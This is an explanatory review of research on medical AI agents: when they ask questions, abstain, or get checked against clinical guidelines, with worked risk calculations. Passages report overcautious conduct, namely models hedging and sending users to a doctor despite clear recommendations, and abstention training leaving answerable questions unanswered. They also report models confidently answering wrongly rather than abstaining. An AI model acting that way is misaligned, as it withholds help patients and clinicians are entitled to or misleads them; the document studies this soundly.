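These gains came from a test in which the prompt required the models to ask questions. When questions were optional, the models rarely asked any, even when the report lacked most of the information they needed. In a separate test of telling short reports from full ones, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Rewording the prompt gave limited improvement. All these models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show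 that an agent that uses answers well may still fail to recognise when it needs to ask.

The study also shows that some questions waste the user's time. The agents sometimes asked which files to change when they could have searched the code to find out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems with this information and 38% without it. Qwen 3 Coder solved slightly fewer with it (52%) than without it (55%), because it tended to search the code again anyway. A medical agent would make the same mistake if it asked the doctor about an earlier stroke and then searched the old discharge letters anyway.

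Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, address the failure to notice gaps by checking for them separately from the work on the task. The idea resembles the confidence check in MediQ. An agent writing a repair may fill a gap with whatever suits its plan, while a separate check only has to decide whether the instruction is complete. If the request is to "sort out" the blood thinner, the check could flag that nobody has said whether the agent may prescribe, before work on calculating the score begins.

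Any such check also needs testing on complete requests, because an agent that always asks would score perfectly on a test made up only of incomplete ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details from half of its test tasks, for instance by deleting "black" and "leather" from a shopping request, and leaves the other half intact. The agent has to ask about the incomplete tasks and carry out the others without asking.

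### Weighing questions against tests

Diagnosis often depends on facts that no one remembers or has recorded, and that require a scan or blood test to obtain. The agent has to decide whether to order a test or whether another question would do as well. Microsoft built its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to make that choice. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

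Each simulated case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. At every turn, the system may ask questions, order tests or give its one final diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals only what the system specifically requests. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if both would lead to largely the same treatment.

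In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for general physicians working under the same conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials. In the 2025 version, physicians could not look anything up and solved 20% of the hard cases.

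The method set out in 2025 has a single language model play a panel of five doctors instead of using a formula like MedClarify's. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. The second proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish the leading diagnoses. The third argues against the most likely diagnosis and looks for evidence that could refute it. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees on the next step, and it gives a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold.

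The study measures cost in US dollars. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions in a row, until the system orders a test. Software converts each test into a standard American billing code and looks up the price in a large health system's 2023 price list. An extra question during a visit is therefore free, while a scan may cost a lot, so a system trying to keep costs down will ask as much as it can before ordering anything. The total leaves out pain, risk and waiting time, which Nori and colleagues acknowledge a practical system would also have to consider.

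In one case, a well-chosen question avoided expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, focused on a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons within the hospital from the first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed this, for a total cost of $795. Nori and colleagues concluded that o3 on its own ordered reasonable tests for the diagnoses it was considering, but not the tests that would reduce uncertainty most for the money.

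Both the physicians and the system could ask questions, so comparing them does not show how much of the system's success came from asking. The panel was not the main reason for the high scores either. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5, with only a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases at about $8,400 each. The panel added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case. It raised GPT-5.5's score more, from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases it made little difference, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Strong models can evidently conduct a good inquiry on their own if the task requires one, and on hard cases the panel lowered costs more consistently than it raised scores.

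Some features of the test limit what the scores mean. The physicians were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists, and the reference diagnoses for the emergency cases were uncertain. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13.

The gatekeeper also makes asking more rewarding than it would be in a hospital. When the system requests a finding that the case file does not contain, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result without marking it as invented. Nori and colleagues chose this design because the gatekeeper's reply in early trials, "Not Available", revealed that the question was on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, found only eight that might be a problem. But the design means that every sensible question gets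 an informative answer. In a real hospital, an agent that asks about the earlier stroke of a man with atrial fibrillation may find that he doesn't remember, his family doesn't know and the hospital that treated him has lost the file.

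## Withholding an answer when the evidence does not settle it

When nobody can supply a missing fact, the agent must either answer without it or abstain (decline to answer). Supporters of abstention argue that a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a delay. It can lead to harmful treatment and end the search for the real cause, whereas a doctor who gets no answer can usually keep investigating.

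A wrong answer can also worsen the doctor's own judgement. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points among physicians who saw mistaken suggestions from a language model. The physicians had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the suggestions.

An agent that abstains can still be useful. If the man with atrial fibrillation is at the hospital that uses CHADS2, the agent can report that he scores between 1 and 4, name the two missing facts and suggest a blood test for diabetes. The agent leaves open only whether he is at high risk.

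### When an answer is worth giving

Selective prediction means letting a model answer some cases and pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested this with Qwen 3.8 27B, a mid-sized open model. They made four cases from each of 50 synthetic patients, showing the model a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence. The model gave a diagnosis in 137 of the 200 cases and abstained in the other 63. Of its diagnoses, 32 were wrong, so its coverage was 68.5% and its risk 23%. A model can achieve a very low risk by answering only the easiest cases, so its risk is hard to interpret without its coverage.

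How sure should an agent be before it answers? Suppose that its best answer has a probability p of being right, that a wrong answer costs W, and that handing the case over costs D. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p) × W on average, so the agent should answer only if:

(1 − p) × W < D, or equivalently p > 1 − D/W

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a handover (W = 10 and D = 1), the agent needs at least a 90% chance of being right to justify answering. With the previous section's invented rates of diabetes and stroke, the man has a 67.5% chance of not being at high risk. The expected penalty is 0.325 × 10 = 3.25 for telling the doctor "not high risk", 6.75 for "high risk", and 1 for handing over, so the agent should abstain. A blood test that ruled out diabetes would raise the chance that he is not at high risk to exactly 90%, where answering "not high risk" and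 handing over have the same expected penalty.

The threshold for answering depends on the setting. In a remote clinic where no doctor will be available until morning, a handover might carry a penalty of 4 instead of 1. The threshold would then fall to 0.6, and the agent should say "not high risk" and explain its doubts.

One of the two possible mistakes may also be worse than the other. If wrongly calling the man high risk carried a penalty of only 1.2, the average penalty for that answer would be 0.675 × 1.2 = 0.81. That is less than the penalty for a handover, even though the answer is probably wrong. The same reasoning supports treating a dangerous condition on suspicion, though it suits a cheap and safe treatment better than a blood thinner.

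The rule also assumes that the agent's estimate of p is accurate. MedClarify's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.16 on average, which is more than the 0.1 between a threshold of 0.9 and certainty. An agent with errors that large could meet the threshold on cases it should hand over.

### A shortlist with a known error rate

Conformal prediction is a way to get a reliable error rate out of a model whose stated confidence is unreliable. It uses the model's record on past cases to decide how much its probabilities are worth. In its simplest form, for questions with a fixed list of possible answers, it works as follows:

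1. Collect past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each case by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. Find the cut-off that 90% of the scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the limited number of cases.
4. In a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and keep each one that does not exceed the cut-off.

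If the new cases resemble the old ones, the shortlist will include the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even for an overconfident model. Such a model often gives the right answer a low probability, which raises the cut-off and makes its shortlists longer. The agent can give the answer if only one is left, or abstain and pass the shortlist to the doctor if there are several.

If the cut-off is 0.7, any answer with a probability of at least 0.3 stays on the list. For the man with atrial fibrillation, both "not high risk" (0.675) and "high risk" (0.325) stay on the list, so the agent abstains.

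With a cut-off of 0.6, only "not high risk" would remain. The agent would then give an answer that has a 32.5% chance of being wrong. This is consistent with the method's guaranteed error rate of 10%, which applies to the average over many patients, not to this one.

The guarantee also does not cover the cases that the agent chooses to answer. Suppose that for 50 of 100 patients, the shortlist contains every possible condition. Those 50 lists must include the right one, so all ten permitted errors can fall among the other 50 patients. If each of those patients has a single condition on the list, the agent can be wrong in 20% of the cases it answers.

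The guarantee also no longer holds when the patients change. A cut-off that developers set with patients at a specialist heart clinic may fail in a general practice, and one set last year may fail after a new disease arrives. Even within one hospital, a model's uncertainty estimates can be reliable on average but unreliable in one department. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of these estimates varied with the clinical specialty and the type of question.

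### Guaranteeing the answers that the agent gives

Wang and colleagues tried to limit the error rate among the answers actually given. Their method, ProbeGuard, works with a system that puts each question to the same language model eight times. If the eight answers differ, the system looks up medical texts and tries again, for up to eight rounds. Unanimous answers can still be wrong, because they all come from one model and can share the same misconception. On MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams, all eight answers agreed immediately on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set of questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

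ProbeGuard therefore searches for evidence against each unanimous answer, shows the model what it found and asks again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. A change therefore suggests an error, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change. ProbeGuard combines this result with a check on whether the eight explanations support one another.

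The software then tries different cut-offs on questions with known answers. It accepts a cut-off only if a statistical test shows, at a chosen confidence level, that the error rate among answered questions is below the target. It sets separate cut-offs for questions on which the model agreed at once and those on which agreement came later. A simpler method with a single cut-off for all questions aimed for a 10% error rate but produced 15.7%.

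With a target error rate of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9% of those wrong. The questions it answered made up about 32% of the whole exam set. When calibrated on more past questions, it could answer 89% of the unanimous ones at the same target, or 22% of them at a target of 10%. When the researchers pooled calibration questions from two exam collections, the method could not certify any answers, because the collections had different error rates. A hospital would need a good supply of its own past cases with known outcomes, and would have to repeat the calibration when its mix of patients changed. Wang and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they have not shown that the method works on a doctor's free-text request.

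### How seldom models abstain

Developers could avoid much of this machinery if models abstained at the right times on their own. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with MedAbstain, a benchmark of about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students and doctors. Each question comes in four versions. Two use the original question, one with an option to abstain and one without. For the other two, GPT-4.1-mini picked the fact whose removal would most obscure the answer and rewrote the question without it, again with and without the option to abstain.

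The table shows some of the results on MedQA, when models answered directly and saw no worked examples.

| Model | Correct on the original question | Abstained, full question | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.1% | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 38.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3% | 40.9% | 39.0% |

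The strongest models in the table rarely abstained. When the key fact was missing and abstaining was an option, GPT-4.1 got 35% of the questions wrong and never abstained. The weakest model abstained often, but no more often when a fact was missing, so the missing fact was not what made it abstain.

Qwen2.5 7B abstained more when the key fact was missing, but it was poor at choosing which questions to abstain on. On the full questions, the option to abstain cut its wrong answers from 46% to 24% of all questions, and its right answers from 54% to 38%. Among the questions it still answered, the error rate fell only from 46% to 38%, which is little better than if it had abstained at random.

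Human reviewers judged a sample of the altered questions for the Qwen models and thought abstention was right in 38 of 49 cases. The model abstained in five of those 38 (13%) and in two of the other 11.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an explicit option to abstain improves safe abstention more than using a larger model or more elaborate prompting. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference overall, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less with "thinking" mode on. But the evidence for the option's effect is partly an artefact of measuring uncertainty by the length of the conformal shortlist, because adding an option gives the list one more entry to include. For several OpenAI models, the average list grew from 5 entries to 6, which means it contained every option both times.

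The test also gave models little reason to abstain. The basic prompt stated that one option was correct, asked for the model's "best effort" to select it, and did not mention that a wrong answer could do harm. The zeros for the OpenAI models also call for some caution because they are identical in every condition, and Machcha and colleagues warn that the probabilities closed models expose may contain artefacts. The models are also old. By April 2026 the best score on Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) leaderboard was 96.5%, though a high score on complete questions does not show that a model detects incomplete ones.

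*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, a benchmark that removes the correct answer from standard medical exam questions and adds the option "I abstain". The prompt explicitly presents abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The researchers also varied the wrong options and asked the models how confident they were. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

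A model that can work out the correct answer should reject a list from which it has been removed, but a model missing a fact about the patient should say that it does not know. This difference can affect how often a model abstains. *CLEAR* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 medical questions with no correct answer listed. Abstaining was always right, but the model did so in over half of the questions when the option was worded as a rejection of the listed answers and in only a quarter when it was worded as "I don't know". The version that hides the question avoids this problem, because the model has nothing to base an answer on.

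### What abstention costs the patient

Critics of abstention point out that handing a case over to a clinician can delay treatment and may lead to tests that a good answer would have made unnecessary. An agent may also abstain by mistake, for example when the missing facts could not change the conclusion. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a study of general reasoning, warns that training models to abstain can make them leave well-defined questions unanswered and withhold useful information.

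Abstention can also change what the clinician does next. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, using written cases drawn from 45 hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, or any combination, and each condition had its own standard treatment.

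Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each condition. One group, chosen at random, saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong score and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood this to mean no opinion either way. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the system would hide.

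| | Clinician alone | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad scores stopped the clinicians from overtreating, but they still missed as many needed treatments as the group that saw them. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, or gave more weight to the conditions that the model did score. The overall drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the two groups also differed in other ways, such as age and training.

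This is a serious result for supporters of abstention, because the researchers gave the system in the study the correct diagnoses, which made it far better at spotting its own errors than any real system. The result also suggests that an agent should do more than say it is deferring. A message such as "I cannot rule out pneumonia, and the X-ray does not settle it" would keep the condition in the doctor's mind, though the study did not test this.

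Supporters reply that these harms are a reason to put the right price on abstention, and no reason to forbid it. The cost of a handover should include the delay, the extra tests and the errors that the clinician will make. If the clinician who takes over would be wrong in a fraction e of such cases, and those errors are as costly as the agent's, a handover costs D + e × W. The agent should then answer if:

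p > 1 − e − D/W

With W = 10 and D = 1 as before, if the clinician would be wrong one time in ten, the confidence the agent needs to answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The agent would still abstain on the man's stroke risk, since 0.675 is below 0.8, but it would hand over fewer cases overall. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), which compares models and physicians as graders of clinical answers, describes a similar aim of deferring likely errors while preserving useful coverage. The physicians in that study abstained more often as the questions got harder.

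The same penalties can show whether a whole system abstains too much or too little, and developers can build them into training scores. In Yang and Wu's test of 200 cases, Qwen gave 32 wrong diagnoses and abstained 63 times. With W = 10 for each wrong diagnosis and D = 1 for each abstention, its total penalty is 320 + 63 = 383. Handing over all 200 cases would have given a total of only 200, so under these penalties the model answered far too readily. But if the clinicians who took over were wrong in one case in five, each handover would add 3 (1 + 0.2 × 10), and the model would have a lower total than handing over every case, at 509 against 600. The value of an agent's abstention therefore depends on how well the clinician would do with the same patient, which multiple-choice tests such as MedAbstain and MedQAbstain do not measure.

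## Checking the agent against medical guidelines

Asking and abstaining both depend on an estimate of the agent's confidence, which usually comes from the model itself and can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues found with ProbeGuard that eight answers from one model can all agree and still be mistaken. Supporters of guideline checks would rather measure the agent against a standard from outside the model, and medicine already has such standards in its expert-written clinical guidelines.

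A guideline is explicit, so software can compare it with the agent's work item by item. For the man with atrial fibrillation, a checker can look for all five CHADS2 risk factors and report that two are missing, whereas a model working from memory may enter zero for both. Unlike a statement that the model is 70% sure, a guideline also gives the doctor something to look up. The doctor can open the same document, see which requirement the agent missed, and overrule the check if it makes no sense for this patient.

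Cost is another reason to check agents against guidelines. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* that an agent can easily produce a diagnosis, but checking one often takes an expert. Paying doctors to label enough of an agent's work to train a checker is often too expensive, and guidelines already contain much of the knowledge the doctors would supply. Guidelines also cover the steps that lead to a diagnosis, so a check can catch an agent that named the right disease without examining the patient.

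### From ignoring guidelines to following them

Two years ago, language models were poor at following guidelines. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann et al., 2024) tested the models of the time on the records of 2,400 real patients who came to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). Standard tests distinguish these conditions well, and the records contained the test results.

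The models diagnosed patients significantly less accurately than physicians did. They followed neither diagnostic nor treatment guidelines, and they could not reliably interpret laboratory results. They also often failed to follow instructions, and their answers changed with the amount and order of the information they received. The order of the information doesn't affect what is wrong with the patient, so a model whose answers depend on it cannot be applying a medical rule consistently.

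*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works inside a sandboxed copy of a hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and admits the patient. The cases come from the Boston hospital database that Hager and colleagues used, but cover four more diseases. MIRA's tools accept only valid codes, such as those for 246 laboratory tests, so the agent cannot order a laboratory test that does not exist, but it can still order the wrong one.

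MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 cases. Physicians worked through 311 of them with the same simulated patients and tools. On those cases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a second group of mostly junior doctors.

The researchers compared drug orders with published guidelines, using only patients whom both MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly. On average, MIRA's adherence was 35 percentage points higher than the board-certified physicians'. For example, it was more likely to order intravenous fluids for pancreatitis, and it followed the advice on pain relief more consistently. Its antibiotic orders fully matched the guidelines only for pneumonia. A language model graded the orders, and a physician who rechecked 256 of its judgements agreed with 94.5% of them.

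The way hospitals divide work may explain part of the gap. Kather notes in the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* that the ward team often starts supportive treatment after admission, whereas MIRA tended to order it in the emergency department. Doctors who left these orders to the ward team may therefore have lost marks for omissions that would not have harmed the patient.

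MIRA also made cautious decisions about whom to admit. In 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lungs, the researchers used two standard risk scores to determine the right decision, but didn't give MIRA the scores or tell it to use them. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

A board-certified physician reviewed MIRA's orders for 56 patients for drug safety. The physician found no serious drug interactions, no conflicts with allergies, no doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function and no unsafe opioid orders. Three treatments were duplicated, all clinically reasonable but with instructions that could have been clearer. Of 468 prescriptions, 97% gave the correct route, such as by mouth or into a vein. These results are good, but the sample is so small that the true rate of serious interactions could still be as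 high as about 5%. A pharmacy editorial, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, argues that the current evidence may support supervised use of such agents in selected workflows, but does not justify letting them prescribe on their own.

MIRA did not look up any guidelines. Its agreement with them came from what its underlying models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, had learned in training. The study shows that an agent can follow guidelines far better than the models of 2024 did, but it does not test whether checking an agent against a guideline makes it more reliable.

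### Turning a guideline into a probability

Zhang and colleagues did test this. Their method, GLEAN, reads the record of an agent's work on a case (a "run") and estimates the probability that the final diagnosis is correct. It has five steps:

1. The software retrieves one or more guidelines for the diagnosis the agent has proposed.
2. A language model acting as judge reads a guideline and the run so far, and answers yes or no to whether the next step fits the guideline. The step's score, s, is the probability the judge gave to "yes", divided by the total it gave to "yes" and "no".
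3. The software converts each score into log-odds and adds them up, giving later steps more weight.
4. A formula fitted to past runs with known outcomes converts the total into a probability.
5. If that probability is too uncertain, the software consults more guidelines, including some for competing diagnoses.

The reason for adding log-odds comes from Bayes' rule. The log-odds that a diagnosis is correct, after a new step, equal the log-odds before it plus the evidence from that step. Strictly, the evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely the step would be in a run that ends correctly than in one that ends wrongly. Nobody can calculate that for free text, so GLEAN uses the fit with the guideline as a substitute. For a run with three steps, the total is:

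S = L₃ + 0.5 × L₂ + 0.25 × L₁, where L = ln(s / (1 − s))

A score above 0.5 raises the total, a score below 0.5 lowers it, and a score of exactly 0.5 has log-odds of zero and leaves it unchanged. The discount of 0.5 per step limits the effect of early steps, which an agent takes when it has little information. In a long run, this could give too little weight to something important, since a step four before the last counts only a sixteenth as much. The judge sees the earlier steps when it scores a later one, which reduces this problem.

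Suppose an agent diagnoses cholecystitis in a woman with upper abdominal pain. The scores in this table are invented. The last two columns show what happens when the software also consults a guideline for pancreatitis.

| Step | Fit with cholecystitis guideline | Log-odds | Weight | Contribution | Fit with pancreatitis guideline | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History: pain and vomiting | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
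| Examination: tender in the middle, not under the right ribs | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.70 | −0.29 |
| Blood tests: inflammation and a high level of lipase, a pancreatic enzyme | 0.85 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Total | | | | 1.88 | | 1.14 |

The total of 1.88 is not yet a probability, because the judge's scores may be systematically too high or too low. GLEAN corrects for this by logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to past runs:

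p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wS + b))

Bayesian logistic regression keeps a range of plausible values for w and b, where ordinary logistic regression finds the single best value for each. It then averages the resulting probabilities, which helps avoid overconfidence when there are few past runs to learn from. Zhang and colleagues used 100 labelled runs and 2,000 draws from the range. If we simplify by setting w = 0.8 and b = −0.4, a total of 1.88 gives a probability of 75%.

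A probability of 75% has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.5, so the software would make extra checks. One check adds another guideline on the same disease. The other, called a differential check, scores each step against guidelines for competing diagnoses and subtracts a fifth of the strongest competitor's log-odds. The history in the example fits both diseases equally well, so its log-odds fall from 1.39 to 1.11. The corrected total is 1.14, and the probability that the woman has cholecystitis drops to 62%.

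### What the guidelines added

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on patients with diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis, using the agent set-up from Hager and colleagues. They collected 2,000 runs from each of two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 30B. Half of the runs ended in the right diagnosis.

One measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across all three diseases pooled, GLEAN with the extra checks reached 0.947 for the smaller model and 0.956 for the larger. For single diseases, the figure ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

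AUROC measures only the ranking, so a checker could score well even if all its probabilities were far too high. The Brier score penalizes such errors. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A probability of 75% scores 0.06 if the diagnosis is right and 0.56 if it is wrong, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. GLEAN scored 0.095 and 0.085 for the two models.

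This table shows the effect of adding the parts of the method one at a time, for the smaller model with a single guideline and no extra checks. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| What the judge used | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer only | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| The agent's steps as well | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| A guideline as well | 0.79 | 0.26 |
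| Scores added up over the steps | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| The total converted by regression | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The guideline and the adding-up account for most of the improvement in ranking. They also account for much of the improvement in calibration, though a little over half of it comes from the regression. A further test supports the use of guidelines more directly. When the researchers ran the whole method with an empty placeholder instead of the guideline, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.63. With a short summary of the guideline, it was 0.76. The full guideline therefore gave the judge information it did not otherwise use, including details missing from the summary.

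GLEAN can also choose among several attempts at the same case. When the agent tried each case up to 16 times and GLEAN kept the diagnosis with the highest score, overall accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. For the larger model, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 73.8% with four attempts and 78.3% with 16, whereas choosing the most common answer reached 70.0%. In the example above, if another attempt had diagnosed pancreatitis from the same findings, its scores in the table would have given it a probability of 93%, and GLEAN would have chosen it over the attempt that diagnosed cholecystitis.

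Three clinicians reviewed 50 runs with their GLEAN scores. They rated GLEAN's overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5 and commented that the scores showed them where to look. This small study collected opinions and did not measure whether the scores helped the clinicians catch more errors. A hospital would have to fit the regression to its own agent's runs, because an agent that is right nine times in ten needs a different curve from one that is right half the time.

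### Plans that cite their sources

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) uses guidelines earlier, while writing a plan. It divides the work between two agents built on Gemini models (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, *Nature*, June 2026). One agent talks to the patient and keeps track of the case over several visits, and the other plans the tests and treatments.

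The planning agent can draw on 627 documents from two British sources, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice. The collection is too long for the model to read at once, so the agent writes up to five search queries and retrieves about six guidelines, which it reads in full. It then drafts four plans and merges them into one. The software enforces a fixed output structure that requires the agent to analyse the patient, set goals and attach a reference to each recommendation.

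In the trial, AMIE and 21 primary care physicians handled the same 100 scenarios, each with three visits. Trained actors played the patients by text chat, and three specialists, who did not know which plans were AMIE's, rated each case. The specialists found AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the visit, and the physicians' in 72% to 81%. At the third visit, they judged the treatments consistent with guidelines in 97% of AMIE's cases and 79% of the physicians'. AMIE and the physicians picked the relevant guidelines about equally well (91% and 92% at that visit), so AMIE's advantage must have come from how it applied them.

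The design favoured close adherence to the guidelines. Every scenario was built around one NICE document and one from BMJ Best Practice, with a reference plan to match. The physicians worked in Canada and India and may not have known the British guidelines well, though they could read them without a time limit after each consultation.

The fixed structure ensures that AMIE cites something, but not that the cited passage supports the recommendation. Liévin and colleagues suggest that later systems could verify citations as they go. A doctor who sees a reference beside every line may be less inclined to check the references, which is another form of automation bias.

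An agent can also have the right document and still use it incorrectly. The researchers wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, choosing ones that Gemini had needed the drug's official label to answer. Access to drug information raised AMIE's accuracy from 52.8% to 73.8% on the easier questions, but only from 50.6% to 57.9% on the harder ones, so it still got about four in ten of those wrong. The physicians also improved when they could read the labels, reaching 67.4% on the easier questions and 47.8% on the harder ones.

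### When models hedge or lose details

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use a general model that hasn't been given a medical guideline. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared the answers of 35 such models with all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had published by May 2025. In a typical question, a 70-year-old man who has smoked asks whether he should be scanned for a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen.

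In 2025, the best model's advice matched the official recommendation in 66.9% of cases, and the worst model's in 45.2%. A year later, Claude Opus 4.8 did best in a largely new group of models, matching the recommendation in 87.8% of cases. Asking models to reason step by step raised the best result to 96.0%.

Most mismatches came from hedging. The models tended to tell the user to seek more information or see a doctor even when the Task Force had given a clear answer. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a letter grade on the Task Force's own scale, which left no room for hedging, the best 2026 model matched in 94.4% of cases. It could evidently reproduce most of the recommendations but did not always state them clearly in its advice. A guideline check can therefore detect too little caution and also too much, which a check for unsupported claims would miss.

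The models did worst on recommendations graded "I", for insufficient evidence. Across the ten models tested in 2026, only 41% of answers matched in those cases, compared with 93% for grade A, the strongest recommendation. This is a large category, with 58 of the 142 recommendations. A faithful answer would state that the experts found too little evidence to judge, which differs both from a recommendation and from vague advice to ask a doctor. (Another language model did the marking in this study, with high agreement between its two rounds.)

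Unlike preventive advice, which takes a single answer, a diagnosis may involve several departments. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital in which each patient goes through triage, a specialist consultation, tests, and then a final diagnosis and treatment plan. The model being tested plays the staff at every stage and has to write up each encounter for the next stage. If the evidence remains inconclusive, the model can send the patient back for more tests or call a meeting of several specialists.

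Zhu and colleagues score the process as well as the diagnosis. They measure whether the model asked for the essential information, whether its reasoning was consistent from one stage to the next, and whether it used the results of the tests it had ordered. To score the choice of tests, they divide the number of tests ordered by both the model and the real doctors by the number ordered by either. For example, if the model ordered four tests and the doctors ordered five, with three in common, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. This is a weaker standard than a guideline because it compares the model with what one team did for one patient, and that team may have ordered too many tests or missed something.

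Most of the models struggled with the length of the pathway. They hallucinated and lost important diagnostic details, sometimes because they focused on the current stage and lost track of the wider diagnosis. Extra reasoning steps sometimes made the results worse. These were models from 2025, and the leading ones could already complete the pathways reliably, but the failures are still a reason to check each stage separately. If a patient mentions "a funny turn" at triage and the note leaves it out, the specialist could follow the guideline perfectly from then on and still be relying on an incomplete history.

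### Where a guideline can mislead the check

GLEAN selects guidelines based on the agent's diagnosis, which risks confirming a mistake. Many diseases share symptoms, so a run that ends in the wrong diagnosis can still fit that disease's guideline fairly well. In the example, the blood tests scored 0.85 for cholecystitis because they showed inflammation, even though the high lipase pointed to the pancreas.

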